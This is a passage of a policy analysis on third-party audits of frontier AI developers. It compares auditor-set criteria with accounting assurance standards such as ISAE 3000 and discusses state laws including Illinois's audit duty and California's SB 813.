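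The two sides disagree most about who should write the criteria. An auditor with the power Brundage and colleagues describe could add sabotage to the scope without the developer's consent. That is a much stronger remedy for a narrow plan than a refusal, but the auditor could also choose criteria that suit its expertise, or that other auditors can't apply consistently, and then approve its own choice. Some outside body would need to check the auditor's criteria too.

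The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that either approach will produce good criteria quickly. It reports little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise, and describes building evaluations that measure what assessors intend as notoriously difficult. A new institution would face the same scientific problems as an accounting firm. But it could decide which risks every developer must discuss, even those nobody can yet measure, which would remove much of the developer's freedom to choose a convenient list.

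The three frontier laws already define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed their common approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that the California bills would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua. Separate regimes could help a developer choose the shortest list of threats, but the greater danger may be that every state copies the same omissions.

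The two approaches have begun to mix. Two contributors to the paper by Brundage and colleagues came from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the AICPA's partner in its new certification. SB 813 creates a new kind of approved verifier but requires the state agency to align its criteria with existing assurance standards as far as practicable. Combining the approaches seems the better way to deal with a narrow testing scope, because ISAE 3000 already contains a duty to refuse unsuitable criteria and a new body could extend that duty to verifiers who aren't accountants. The agency must publish its criteria by January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so the first Illinois auditors may have to plan their work without them.
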